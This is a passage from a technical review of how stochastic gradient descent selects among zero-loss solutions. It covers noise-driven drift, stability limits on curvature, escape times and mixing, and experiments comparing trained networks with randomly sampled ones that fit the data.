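The model in those experiments had 100 weights and 40 training examples, and 5 of the true weights were nonzero. SGD found weights that predicted well, both with label noise and with simulated batch noise. Gradient descent did not, with or without Gaussian noise, even though HaoChen and colleagues tuned the strength of the Gaussian noise and ran that version four times as long. The Gaussian noise eventually made the weights diverge, as the theorem suggests.

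They also trained VGG19, an image classifier, on CIFAR-100 without weight decay or normalisation layers. With batches of 256, adding tuned Gaussian noise improved accuracy by about 2 percentage points. Label noise improved it by about 15 points, enough to match training with batches of 26. All runs made the same number of updates, so differences in that number can't explain the results. This is the most direct evidence that Langevin-type noise and SGD-type noise select different minimisers, although the network runs compare finite training and provide little evidence about equilibrium.

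*What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* strengthens the positive result for a similar model with coefficients β_j = u_j² − v_j². About r·ln d examples are enough, from almost any starting point. The Hessian trace is a weighted sum of the terms u_j² + v_j², each of which has a minimum of |β_j| for a given β_j. Minimising the trace therefore minimises a weighted sum of absolute coefficients, which is a standard way to find sparse solutions. This helps here because the true coefficients are sparse, which needn't hold in other models.

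### Noise that leads to sharper solutions

Label noise lowers the trace only if it is equally strong in all outputs. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (Xu, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) solves the general case for deep linear networks. It assumes that SGD with a small learning rate η effectively minimises the loss plus η/4 times the average squared length of the batch gradient. Among equally good solutions, SGD would then end where the gradient fluctuates least.

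A network with one hidden unit shows how far this can be from the flattest solution. Let the input be 1, the weight into the hidden unit a, and the weights out of it b1 and b2, with targets 1 and 0. The solutions have a·b1 = 1 and b2 = 0, and the Hessian trace is 2a² + b1². The flattest solution has a⁴ = ½ and a trace of about 2.8. If the label noise in the two outputs has variances s1 and s2, the average squared gradient with one example per batch is

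(s1 + s2)a² + s1·b1²,

which is smallest when a⁴ = s1/(s1 + s2). With equal variances this is the flattest solution. If the second output has 10,000 times the noise variance of the first, a is about 0.1, b1 is about 10 and the trace is 100. Noise in an output whose target is zero has made the solution 35 times as sharp.

Their assumption gives the right answer in this example. Multiplying out one SGD step shows that the average change in a² − b1² − b2² is η²(s1·b1² − (s1 + s2)a²) to leading order, and this is zero at the same point. The assumption is less secure for general networks. Wu and Su (2023), in *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, object that earlier derivations of this kind hold only for a limited time, but selection among minima takes a long time.

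Xu and colleagues also found the predicted trend beyond linear networks. In ReLU networks, recurrent networks and transformers, the trace grew as the label noise became more uneven. In a further test, switching to full-batch gradient descent stopped the increase. Whether SGD drifts towards flat solutions thus depends partly on the data.

### Minima that training cannot stay in

Drift takes thousands of steps, but the weights can leave an unstable solution in ten. When the curvature h exceeds 2/η, gradient descent can't stay at a minimum, because each step multiplies the displacement from the minimum by 1 − ηh, which is below −1.

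A minimum has to meet a stricter condition to be stable under SGD than under gradient descent, because the curvature differs between examples. *How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning* (Wu, Ma and E, 2018) gives an example with one weight, two training examples and zero-loss minima at w = 0 and w = 1. The average curvature is 2 at both minima, so they have the same volume around them, and the Gibbs distribution at low temperature gives them equal probability. At w = 0 each example has curvature 2, while at w = 1 the curvatures are 0.2 and 3.8. With η = 0.7, gradient descent is stable at both minima. Near w = 1, however, SGD multiplies the displacement from the minimum by 0.86 or −1.66, depending on the example it draws, so the displacement typically grows by about 20 per cent per step. SGD runs that started right next to w = 1 always ended at w = 0.

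If the single-example curvatures have mean h and standard deviation s, one single-example SGD step with learning rate η multiplies the average squared displacement from the minimum by (1 − ηh)² + η²s². Stability therefore requires s ≤ 1/η, or about √B/η for batches of B examples. Wu, Ma and E tested this on a solution that gradient descent had found for a set of clothing images, some with random labels. The value of s, generalised to many weights, was 51.7 at this solution. With η = 0.1, the limits on s are 10, 20 and 100 for batches of 1, 4 and 100. SGD left the solution when the batch size was 1 or 4 and stayed when it was 100.

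In Wu, Wang and Su (2022), in *The alignment property of SGD noise*, the condition becomes one on the Hessian alone. Near an exact fit, the covariance of single-example gradients is roughly 2L·H, so noise is strongest in the steepest directions. This noise adds about η²L·‖H‖²/B to the average loss at each step, where the Frobenius norm ‖H‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared curvatures. If the addition is larger than L itself, the loss must grow on average, so a stable solution needs

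‖H‖ ≤ √B/η,

up to a factor for imperfect alignment between noise and Hessian. In the convolutional networks they measured, the alignment was close to perfect. Above the limit the loss grows exponentially, and in their small-scale tests ten steps were enough to reach high loss. Isotropic noise with the same total variance gives the condition tr(H) ≤ √(dB)/η, which loosens as the network grows because most of the noise falls in flat directions.

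For batches of one example, Wu and Su prove that stability requires tr(H) ≤ 2/η. To compare this with the limit for gradient descent, suppose the n output gradients are perpendicular and each has squared length G. An SGD step on one example multiplies the displacement along that example's gradient by 1 − ηG, so stability requires G ≤ 2/η. The full Hessian has n nonzero eigenvalues, all equal to G/n, so its trace is G. Gradient descent requires only G/n ≤ 2/η, which allows a trace n times as large.

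These limits apply to averages of squared values, which a few extreme runs can dominate. Some solutions that exceed the limits still pass the Lyapunov test in *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks*, and a typical run can stay at such a solution.

Stability rules out some solutions but doesn't choose among the rest. Wu, Ma and E trained with full-batch gradient descent at learning rates of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5, for which stability limits the curvature to 40, 20 and 4. On the clothing images the final curvatures were 39.3, 19.6 and 3.9, so training ended at nearly the sharpest solutions allowed, although flatter ones existed. They suggest that sharp solutions may be far more numerous than flat ones. If that is right, counting solutions favours sharp ones, whereas the volume argument is usually taken to favour flat ones.

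### Four measures that disagree

"Flat" has meant four different things in these accounts. Consider four possible solutions, each with three directions leading out of Z0:

| Solution | Curvatures | Determinant | Trace | Frobenius norm | Largest curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 10, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1 | 10.2 | 10.0 | 10 |
| P2 | 5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.25 | 6 | 5.05 | 5 |
| P3 | 3.5, 2, 2 | 14 | 7.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
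| P4 | 3, 3, 3 | 27 | 9 | 5.2 | 3 |

Each solution is the flattest by a different measure. P1 is the flattest by determinant, so it has the highest Gibbs density, about 16 times that of P4, but it is the sharpest by the other three measures. With η = 0.25, gradient descent can't stay at P1, and SGD with single-example batches can't stay at P4 either, because P4's trace is above 8. The label-noise penalty of Damian and colleagues is lowest at P2 for η = 0.1, at P3 for η = 0.3 and at P4 for η = 0.56, but it is never lowest at P1.

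The choice of measure also affects generalisation. In diagonal linear networks, which include the sparse regression models above, Wu and Su show that the trace roughly corresponds to the sum of the absolute coefficients, the Frobenius norm to the square root of the sum of their squares, and the largest curvature to the largest coefficient. Limiting only the largest coefficient does little to prevent overfitting, which may be why SGD's stricter stability condition helps where gradient descent's doesn't.

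So we can't tell from a small trace at SGD's solutions whether volume, drift or instability produced it. Comparisons across network sizes are more informative. When Wu, Wang and Su enlarged their networks, the Frobenius norm at SGD's solutions stayed almost constant while the trace rose significantly. For VGG-16 and VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10, the measured norm was also close to the stability limit.

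## Whether training runs long enough to reach equilibrium

A stationary distribution describes the long-run behaviour of a process, but not how long the process takes to reach it. Even if SGD's stationary distribution were the Gibbs distribution, a run of 100,000 steps could stop long before the distribution of the weights came close to it. The minimum reached would then depend on the starting point and the learning-rate schedule, as well as on volume.

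### How long it takes to leave a minimum

The mixing time of a process is how long its distribution takes to get close to the stationary one, whatever the starting point. It can be very long even when the process looks settled. Weights in a basin with a high rim soon spread out over the basin, but they stay there for a very long time before a rare series of random kicks carries them over the rim. Physicists call such a state metastable. The training loss looks as steady in a metastable state as in equilibrium.

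For Langevin dynamics, the average time to leave a minimum grows like exp(ΔL/T), where ΔL is the height of the lowest pass out of the basin, measured from the minimum. This is the Arrhenius law, which chemists use for reaction rates. The Eyring-Kramers formula adds the factor in front. Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020), in *A Diffusion Theory for Deep Learning Dynamics*, state it as

τ = (2π/|h_b|) · √(|det H_b| / det H_a) · exp(ΔL/T),

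where H_a is the Hessian at the minimum, H_b is the Hessian at the pass and h_b is the one negative curvature there. Time here means the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. The formula is accurate when T is well below ΔL.

For example, take a single weight and two wells, A with loss 0 and C with loss 0.005, separated by a pass with loss 0.015. The curvature has size 1 at both minima and at the pass, and η is 0.1. At T = 0.005, leaving C takes roughly 460 steps, but A holds only 73 per cent of the Gibbs probability. At T = 0.0005, A holds 99.995 per cent, but leaving C takes about 30 billion steps. So when the temperature is low enough to put nearly all the probability on the deeper minimum, it is too low for a run that starts in the other well to get there.

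The formula also accounts for the preference for volume. If two wells share a pass, the ratio of their escape times equals the ratio of their Gibbs masses. Langevin dynamics favours wide wells because the weights take longer to leave them, so the preference appears only in runs long enough for the weights to leave at least some wells. In high dimensions, the square root in front of the exponential can matter more than the exponential itself. If a well is one per cent wider than its pass in each of a million directions, the square root is about 10^4321, regardless of the pass's height.

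### A guarantee for Langevin-type training

*Non-Convex Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (Raginsky, Rakhlin and Telgarsky, 2017) analyses a version of SGD that adds Gaussian noise of variance 2ηT to every weight at each step. The paper assumes that the gradient changes at a bounded rate and that gradient descent pulls the weights back towards the origin when they are far from it. Weight decay ensures the second condition if the gradient of the original loss is bounded.

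Under these conditions, the distribution of the weights gets arbitrarily close to the Gibbs distribution, given enough steps, a small enough learning rate η and accurate enough gradients. A run that met this guarantee would also reproduce the volume ratios between well-separated basins. Batch noise counts as an error in the theorem, and Raginsky and colleagues suggest using batches of at least 1/η examples to keep it small.

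Their bound on the average excess loss of a Gibbs sample is about dT·log(1/T), so to keep the bound fixed, T has to fall slightly faster than 1/d as the number of weights d grows. With a million weights, an excess of 0.01 requires a temperature below about 10^(−8), which is consistent with equipartition.

The spectral gap sets the rate at which Langevin dynamics approaches equilibrium, and the number of steps needed grows with the inverse of this gap. Raginsky and colleagues' general estimate allows the inverse to be as large as exp(d + 1/T), up to constants in the exponent. At T = 10^(−8) that exponent is about 10^8. They call the estimate "very conservative", and for a smoothed loss closely related to the Entropy-SGD objective they give a bound without d in it. But the exponential dependence on 1/T is unavoidable when there are several local minima, and since T has to shrink like 1/d, the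 exponent still grows with d.

They also consider a temperature of about 1/log n, at which exp(1/T) grows only as a power of n. For n = 50,000 examples, this temperature is 0.09. With a million weights, the bound on the excess loss is then above 200,000, ignoring constants, which is too large to be useful.

### Why the guarantee is empty for plain SGD

In the proof, one first chooses T, then a training time long enough for Langevin dynamics to equilibrate, and finally a learning rate η small enough for the discrete steps to follow the continuous process for that long. The approximation error grows like the training time multiplied by η^(1/4), so a small enough η can always make it as small as needed.

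Plain SGD doesn't allow this order of choices, because its temperature is T = ησ²/(2B). Reducing η also lowers T, so the time to equilibrium grows like exp(C/η) for some constant C. That is far faster than η^(1/4) shrinks, so the error bound goes to infinity. Azizian and colleagues, in their work on SGD's long-run distribution, note that the bounds therefore "become vacuous". Malick (2026), in *The long-run behaviour of SGD on nonconvex functions*, also gives the different noise scaling as one reason the Langevin analysis doesn't carry over.

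Showing that SGD is slow requires a lower bound on its convergence time, not just a vacuous upper bound. Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2025) prove both kinds of bound in *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes*. If there is noise in every direction, the average number of steps to reach a global minimum is about exp(E/η) for small step size η, where E depends on the barriers and the noise.

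They illustrate this with a loss that has two weights and three minima in a row. Runs start near the middle minimum, with the global minimum on one side and a trap on the other. Most of the average time to reach the global minimum comes from runs that fall into the trap and climb back out, so the average can be long even when the direct route is easy. In 500 runs at each of several learning rates η, the logarithm of the average time rose almost linearly with 1/η, and the slope was close to the predicted one.

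### Escape rates with SGD's own noise

Xie and colleagues also derive an escape time for batch noise, taking its covariance near a minimum to be H/B. The escape time becomes

τ = (2π/|h_b|) · exp[(2BΔL/η) · (s/h_a + (1 − s)/|h_b|)],

where h_a is the curvature at the minimum in the direction of escape and s is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the path. Curvature now appears in the exponent. With η = 0.1, B = 128, a barrier of 0.004, s = ½ and h_b of size 1, leaving a minimum takes about 1.8 million steps if h_a is 1 and about 18,000 if h_a is 10. With Langevin noise, the same difference in curvature would change the escape time by a factor of only about 3.

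Xie and colleagues conclude that the probability of ending in a valley is proportional to its escape time. This holds when a run is long enough for the weights to leave every valley many times. In a run of 100,000 steps, the weights would probably leave the sharp valley in the example but not the flat one. In a short run, the weights leave valleys whose escape times are well below the length of the run. They stay in any other valley they fall into, so the probabilities of ending in those valleys depend on the start of training.

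Their experiments with small networks confirm that the logarithm of the escape time grows in proportion to B and 1/η. The test of sharpness adds little, because it repeats the test of the learning rate rather than comparing two minima of the same loss. To make a minimum k times as sharp, they replaced L(w) with L(√k·w). In terms of √k·w, SGD on this new loss is exactly SGD on the old loss with learning rate kη.

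The formula also keeps the noise strength fixed within a valley, whereas for squared error the noise fades with the loss. Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021), in *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, use a covariance of 2L·H/B instead. The escape time is then proportional to

(L_b/L_a)^(B/(ηh_a) + 1 − k/2),

where L_a and L_b are the losses at the minimum and the pass, and k is now the number of large curvatures at the minimum. What matters is the ratio of the losses and not their difference. With B = 10, η = 0.1, h_a = 10 and k = 4, the exponent is 9. A barrier of 0.01 contributes a factor of 512 if the minimum has a loss of 0.01, and about 10^18 if it has a loss of 0.0001. If k exceeds 2(B/(ηh_a) + 1), the exponent is negative and the minimum is unstable. Wojtowytsch's threshold, with the missing factor restored, gives the same limit for noise of this strength.

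Mori and colleagues tested the formula on a network with ten hidden units that classifies digits as odd or even. They measured how long the loss took to rise above various thresholds under SGD, and the times followed the predicted power law with k = 9, close to their rough estimate of 10. The loss can cross a threshold without the weights leaving the basin, so these results are better evidence for the noise model than for the claim about barriers.

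SGD can't escape at zero loss, so if it hops between valleys at all, it has to do so before it fits the data.

### Transient freezing

In *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026), Yang, Zhang and colleagues tried to find out when SGD stops hopping between valleys. They trained a network on MNIST with SGD, then continued from many checkpoints with full-batch gradient descent, which has no noise and so descends into whatever valley the weights occupy at that point. Continuations from later checkpoints ended at flatter solutions with lower test loss. They measured flatness as the inverse of the geometric mean of the ten largest Hessian eigenvalues, so it resembles the determinant restricted to ten directions.

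Yang and colleagues define the freezing time as the earliest checkpoint from which all continued runs misclassify nearly the same test images. In most settings, the network froze by the time it classified every training example correctly. They then varied the learning rate η from 0.002 to 0.1 and the batch size B from 10 to 500, with 20 runs per setting from the same initial weights. A larger η/B delayed freezing (with time measured as η times the number of steps), spread the final weights over a larger region and gave flatter solutions. Test accuracy hardly changed on this easy task.

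These measurements are consistent with hopping followed by freezing, but a gradual drift along one connected valley could also make later continuations flatter and more alike. Test errors don't show whether the weights crossed a barrier. Some of the flattening occurs during the noiseless continuations, and Yang and colleagues attribute part of it to the rescaling symmetry of ReLU networks.

Their explanation is a model with two equally deep valleys, one flatter than the other. As training proceeds, both valleys flatten and the barrier between them rises. The noise covariance is proportional to the Hessian, so a valley with curvature h has an effective temperature νh, where ν measures the noise strength. As long as the weights hop freely, the odds of being in the flat valley are, apart from a prefactor,

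exp[(ΔL/ν) · (1/h_flat − 1/h_sharp)].

With curvatures of 1 and 2 and ν = ΔL/4, this ratio is about 7 to 1. The Gibbs distribution would give √2 to 1, because only one direction leads out of each valley. Yang and colleagues' equilibrium value corresponds to 2 to 1 because it omits the square root. So the preference in this model comes mostly from the weaker noise in the flat valley rather than its volume.

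In a fixed landscape, stronger noise weakens the preference. Doubling ν in the example lowers the odds to 2.7 to 1. But stronger noise also keeps the weights hopping until the barrier is higher and the valleys are flatter, which strengthens the preference by more than the noise weakens it. In Yang and colleagues' approximation, the odds at freezing grow as ν to the power (γ − 1)/2, where γ = h_sharp/h_flat. When γ is 2, quadrupling ν therefore doubles the odds. Simulations of the model show the same trend, although the rising barrier and flattening valleys are assumptions of the model, not results.

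### Learning-rate decay

Most training runs lower the learning rate, which cools the weights and makes the result depend on the history of the run. Suppose that Langevin dynamics in the two wells A and C cools slowly, spending about 10,000 units of time near each temperature. At T ≈ 0.0014, leaving C starts to take longer than 10,000 units, so the probability in each well stops changing. A keeps about 98 per cent even if the temperature falls further to 0.0005, where its Gibbs share would be 99.995 per cent.

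Cooling would do less harm to the volume argument if all the wells were quadratic and equally deep. The ratios between their probabilities wouldn't depend on the temperature T, so probabilities that froze early would still be correct, provided the weights had equilibrated while the temperature was high.

Decaying the learning rate can also reduce the number of steps SGD needs. Ozgul and colleagues prove this for losses that are sums of many functions, each depending on only a few weights, possibly after a rotation of the coordinates. With a fixed learning rate η, getting within ε of the lowest loss requires η to be about ε/d or less, because the thermal excess adds up over all the directions. At that learning rate, for some of these losses, SGD needs a number of steps exponential in d to leave a wrong well. With a suitable decaying schedule, SGD gets within ε of the lowest loss with probability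 at least 2/3 in a number of steps polynomial in d and 1/ε.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose each of d weights has its own pair of wells, which differ in depth by Δ and are separated by a barrier of height b. At T = Δ/(2 ln d), each weight is in its shallower well with probability about 1/d², so all d weights are probably in their deeper wells. The time to cross a barrier at this temperature is about d^(2b/Δ), which is polynomial in d. Further cooling then shrinks the fluctuations within the deeper wells.

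The theorem assumes Gaussian noise of equal, constant strength in every direction, and a network's loss isn't known to split into such a sum. Ozgul and colleagues note that no schedule can work quickly for every loss, because global optimisation is NP-hard in general. Kontoyiannis and Meyn find that classical simulated annealing, which cools very slowly, takes time exponential in 1/ε. They recommend exploring at a moderate temperature and then running noiseless gradient descent from the best point found, which adds only about log(1/ε) time. These results concern how fast an algorithm reaches the lowest loss, so they don't determine which zero-loss solution it picks.

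### Are there any barriers?

The exponential times all come from loss barriers, and large networks may have few of them. Draxler and colleagues reported in 2018 that essentially flat paths connect the minima of deep networks, as Xie and colleagues recount. According to Azizian and colleagues, the time to reach a global minimum is not exponential in 1/η if every local minimum is global. Yang and colleagues found barriers on interpolation paths between the endpoints of separate runs, but a curved path might go around them.

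Reaching the zero-loss set Z0 is still much easier than spreading out over it. Langevin noise takes about ℓ²/(2T) units of time to move the weights a distance ℓ along a flat direction. For ℓ = 10, T = 0.0004 and η = 0.1, that is 1.25 million steps. SGD is even slower, because its noise near an exact fit is almost perpendicular to Z0. Xie and colleagues regard diffusion along flat paths as negligible for this reason.

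A path with no loss barrier can still narrow in the middle, as do the low-loss paths in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, where the curvature rises away from the ends. If the ends of such a path were one per cent wider than its middle in each of 60,000 normal directions, the Gibbs density would be 10^259 times lower in the middle than at the ends. Langevin dynamics would hardly ever cross the middle, even if the loss were zero along the whole path.

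Perhaps only the function a network computes needs to reach equilibrium, rather than its weights. Swapping the hidden units of a layer doesn't affect the output, so a layer of 100 units has about 10^158 equivalent orderings, and a run needs to visit only one. *Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses* (Li, 2020) proposes the fast-equilibrium conjecture, that networks with normalisation layers reach equilibrium in function space in a number of steps proportional to 1/(ημ), rather than exponential, where μ is the strength of weight decay.

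With η = 0.1 and μ = 0.0005, 1/(ημ) is 20,000 steps, or about 51 passes through CIFAR-10 in batches of 128. Weight decay takes about that long just to adjust the length of the weight vector, and that length sets the effective learning rate in these networks. Li supports the conjecture with experiments and a heuristic argument.

The freezing experiments on MNIST suggest otherwise. They compare test errors, and therefore functions, and they show that a run keeps nearly the same function after freezing instead of moving on to others. But their main network was a plain multilayer one, so they don't test the conjecture directly. Even if the conjecture is true, learning-rate decay is a problem. Lowering η from 0.1 to 0.01 raises 1/(ημ) to 200,000 steps, so the last phase of training may end before the functions have adjusted to the new rate. Reaching SGD's equilibrium quickly would make the result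 independent of the starting point, but the probability of each function at that equilibrium need not be proportional to its volume.

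## Experiments that compare SGD with random sampling

If SGD selects solutions by volume, an SGD-trained network should predict about as well as a random draw from all the networks that fit the same data. Testing this requires no theory of gradient noise or mixing times. The comparison provides evidence about two separate claims. The first, the volume hypothesis, is that among networks that fit the training data, those that generalise well occupy most of the volume in weight space. The second is that SGD reaches solutions in proportion to their volume, which could be false even if the volume hypothesis is true.

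### Guess and Check

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, use an algorithm called Guess and Check. It draws all the weights from a fixed distribution, and redraws them all until the network classifies every training example correctly.

The first network that passes is a sample from a Gibbs distribution at zero temperature. Let L(w) be the fraction of training examples that the network misclassifies, and let ρ(w) be the density of the distribution that supplies the guesses, which acts as a prior. The Gibbs density with this prior is proportional to

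ρ(w) · exp(−L(w)/T).

As T → 0, the exponential goes to zero for weights that make any error on the training data and stays at 1 for the rest. This leaves the prior restricted to weights that fit the training data, which is the distribution that Guess and Check samples from. Statisticians call it the Bayesian posterior for labels without errors. If the prior is uniform over a box, each set of fitting networks has a probability equal to its share of the fitting volume.

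Under the squared error, the weights that reproduce the targets exactly form a thin surface, and a random draw never lands on it. The weights that achieve zero loss here only have to put every example in the right class, so they fill a region of positive volume, because a small enough change usually leaves the classes the same. Guess and Check therefore tests the broader idea that volume determines which function one gets, rather than the specific density det(H⊥)^(−1/2) along the zero-loss set.

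If a random network fits the data with probability p, Guess and Check needs about 1/p draws. With two classes and labels no easier to fit than coin tosses, 16 examples take about 65,000 draws and 32 take about 4 billion. Real labels can be easier to fit, but the number of draws still grows exponentially with the number of examples. Experiments therefore use very small training sets or estimate the volumes indirectly.

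### A million training runs

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) used an indirect method in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* The outputs of an infinitely wide network with random weights follow a joint Gaussian distribution on any set of inputs, which makes the network a Gaussian process. One can then condition on the training targets with linear algebra instead of drawing random weights until some fit the training data.

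Their main experiment used a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, trained to tell even digits from odd ones on 10,000 MNIST images. They defined a function as a labelling of 100 test images, so there are 2^100, or about 10^30, possible functions. They trained the network a million times from random initial weights, stopping each run at the end of the first pass with no training errors. They also drew a million samples from the Gaussian process.

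The two samples were very similar. The 913 functions that appeared in both made up 97.7 per cent of the SGD runs and 99.96 per cent of the random draws. A few tens of functions accounted for 90 per cent of each sample, and the frequencies of each function in the two samples typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88 per cent for SGD and 1.61 per cent for random sampling.

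These results also show how unevenly weight space is divided among functions. More than half of the 2^100 functions make between 47 and 53 errors on the test images, and only about one in 10^25 makes three or fewer. Yet random sampling mostly produces functions that make very few errors, so these functions must have far more volume than the others. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement for other optimisers, for convolutional networks trained on images of clothing and for a recurrent network trained on film reviews, although some of the comparisons needed rougher approximations.

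Each run started from different random weights, and that alone can produce the agreement, so the agreement doesn't show that noise made SGD sample by volume. In the linear model with one example, the solutions satisfy w1 + w2 = 1. If we draw both initial weights from a Gaussian with variance 1, noiseless gradient descent moves their sum to 1 and leaves the difference w1 − w2 unchanged, so the difference keeps its Gaussian distribution with variance 2. If we instead draw weights from the same Gaussian and keep only those whose sum is extremely close to 1, the difference has exactly the same distribution, because the sum and the difference are independent.

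Very wide networks behave almost like linear models during training, which may explain some of the agreement. Mingard and colleagues also sampled from the neural tangent kernel, which describes gradient descent with infinitesimal steps in an infinitely wide network and so has no batch noise. The kernel samples had an average error of 1.69 per cent, and 65.8 per cent of the SGD runs found a function that also appeared among those samples. A rough match therefore doesn't require batch noise, though the kernel samples missed some functions that SGD found quite often.

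### Small data and the choice of initial weights

Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis under that name and tested it by sampling finite networks directly. With very few training examples, Guess and Check reached test accuracy comparable to SGD's. So did Pattern Search, which changes one weight at a time and uses no gradients. Chiang and colleagues concluded that the loss landscape can explain generalisation without any special bias from gradient descent.

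Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and found that SGD's test accuracy depended on the size of its initial weights. They trained 2,000 copies of LeNet, a small convolutional network, with SGD to separate the digits 0 and 7 using 16 images, and used Guess and Check to find another 2,000 that fit the same images. When both methods drew weights uniformly between −1 and 1, as Chiang and colleagues had done, SGD averaged 83.6 per cent test accuracy and Guess and Check 82.8. With the smaller weights that practitioners normally start from, SGD's accuracy rose to 96.3 per cent and Guess and Check's stayed about the same.

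Large initial weights make the network's outputs large. Once the network classifies every example correctly, its cross-entropy loss is tiny, so the gradients almost vanish and SGD practically stops while the examples are still close to the boundary between the classes. The scale of the weights doesn't affect Guess and Check, because multiplying a layer of this ReLU network by a positive constant changes the size of the outputs but not the predicted class. The earlier match between the two methods therefore depended on initial weights large enough to stop SGD early.

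Properly initialised SGD keeps lowering the loss after it has fitted the labels, whereas Guess and Check stops at the first fit. Peleg and Hein partly addressed this difference by examining SGD after a single pass through the data, when its losses (adjusted for output scale) covered much the same range as those of the random networks. At equal adjusted loss, SGD's networks were still more accurate. They also started SGD from networks that Guess and Check had found, and training improved almost all of them. In this setting, then, SGD finds the networks that generalise best even though they fill only a small part of the fitting volume.

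SGD and random sampling also respond differently to network size. Peleg and Hein tested this with up to 32 training images from MNIST and up to 24 from CIFAR-10. As they widened the networks, SGD's accuracy rose, while random sampling's accuracy and its chance of fitting the data hardly changed. Extra depth lowered the accuracy of randomly sampled networks and either lowered SGD's accuracy or left it unchanged. Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the harm from depth to the architecture.

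Chiang and colleagues reported that width helps random networks too. They compared networks at equal loss after dividing the outputs by the product of the layers' norms, but the meaning of that product changes with width. Peleg and Hein instead divided by the largest slope of the output with respect to the input, measured on the training and test images. The result is roughly the input's distance to the class boundary. When networks were compared at equal loss after this change, wider random networks were less accurate, which reverses the earlier conclusion. The plain average accuracy, which depends on neither adjustment, barely changed with width.

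### Measuring volume without waiting for a fit

For larger training sets, physicists estimate volumes with methods they developed for counting a material's states at each energy. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022) defines the entropy of a region of weight space as the logarithm of its volume. On a toy problem of separating points on a spiral with a small network, the networks in the largest part of the volume that fits the training data had very high test accuracy, which rose with depth.

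Yang, Zhang and colleagues (not the team that studied transient freezing) extended this to four tasks in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability* (2025). They treated each weight as a particle on a line and the training loss as an energy, and confined the weights to a bounded range. They then used a simulation to estimate the volume of weights at each combination of training loss and test performance. At low training loss, the volume was usually largest where test performance was as good as SGD's or better. The published version (2026) adds that the advantage over SGD is larger in narrower networks. In one task, the advantage was gone at a width of 1,000.

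These measurements favour the volume hypothesis but count against the claim that SGD samples by volume. If typical networks that fit the training data predict better than the networks SGD finds, SGD must be reaching atypical ones. The advantage also disappears in wide networks, which is awkward for the volume argument because it was meant to explain why these networks, which have the most surplus weights, generalise.

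Two related studies draw the same contrast between trained and randomly sampled networks on modular arithmetic and similar tasks. Some networks memorise their training examples long before they predict new ones correctly, a delay known as grokking. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* (2025) attributes this delay to optimisers that cool the weights too quickly and trap them in minima that generalise badly, as a liquid can freeze into a glass before its atoms form a crystal. An optimiser built on the volume-counting simulation removed the delay. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compared sampled and trained networks that both generalised well. After memorising new noisy data, networks sampled from high-entropy regions kept about 95 per cent accuracy on their original task, while networks trained with the optimiser AdamW fell to about 75 per cent.

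### Counting binary networks

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, 2026) noticed that the experiments that gave evidence against the volume hypothesis used at most 32 training examples, while those that supported it used many more. To cover the range between, they used training sets of 30, 300 and 600 examples from MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, with equal numbers from each of the ten classes.

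The networks have weights of only +1 or −1, so the volume of a set of networks is the number of networks in it. The base network has 75,958 weights, a deeper one 76,282 and a wider one 151,862. Let g(A, Q) be the number of weight settings that classify A training images and Q test images correctly. A network drawn at random from those with no training errors would typically classify Q test images correctly, where Q is the value that maximises g when A is the total number of training images.

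Guess and Check could never find enough fitting networks here, so they used the Wang-Landau algorithm, which estimates g by a random walk. The walk starts with the guess that g is the same everywhere and then repeats four operations:

1. Flip a few randomly chosen weights, usually three to nine, and compute the new counts A′ and Q′.
2. Accept the change with probability min(1, g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′)), using the current estimate of g.
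3. Multiply the estimate of g at the resulting counts by a factor f, which starts at e ≈ 2.718, and record the visit.
4. When the walk has visited all combinations of A and Q about equally often, replace f by √f and clear the record of visits.

If the estimate of g were correct, the acceptance rule would make the walk visit every combination equally often, however rare its networks are. When a combination receives too many visits, its estimate is too low, and multiplying it by f corrects it. The corrections become finer as f approaches 1. Pakman and colleagues ran several walks in parallel on overlapping ranges of A and Q and let them exchange networks. They allowed at most five training errors and searched a ten-percentage-point range of test accuracy. The longest calculation took 645 hours.

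For comparison, they trained the same networks by full-batch gradient descent and by SGD. The results for the base network are typical:

| Data set | Training examples | Random sampling | Full-batch descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
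| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

On MNIST, SGD's lead over random sampling shrinks from 27.4 percentage points at 30 examples to 6.7 at 600. The distribution of test accuracy among networks that fit the training data also narrows with more data. Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient training matters most when data are scarce, and that the volume of typical solutions explains more as data accumulate. They think this reconciles the findings of Peleg and Hein with those of Yang and colleagues.

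The trend is real but less regular than this summary suggests. Random sampling stayed behind SGD in all 18 combinations of network, data set and training size, and SGD's lead grew slightly between 300 and 600 examples in three of the six cases. The gap in percentage points can also mislead, because it must shrink as both methods approach 100 per cent accuracy. On MNIST, the base network makes 1.7 times as many test errors under random sampling as under full-batch descent at 30 examples, and 2.2 times as many at 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio falls from 1.7 to 1.4. It is therefore still unclear whether random sampling catches up on larger data sets.

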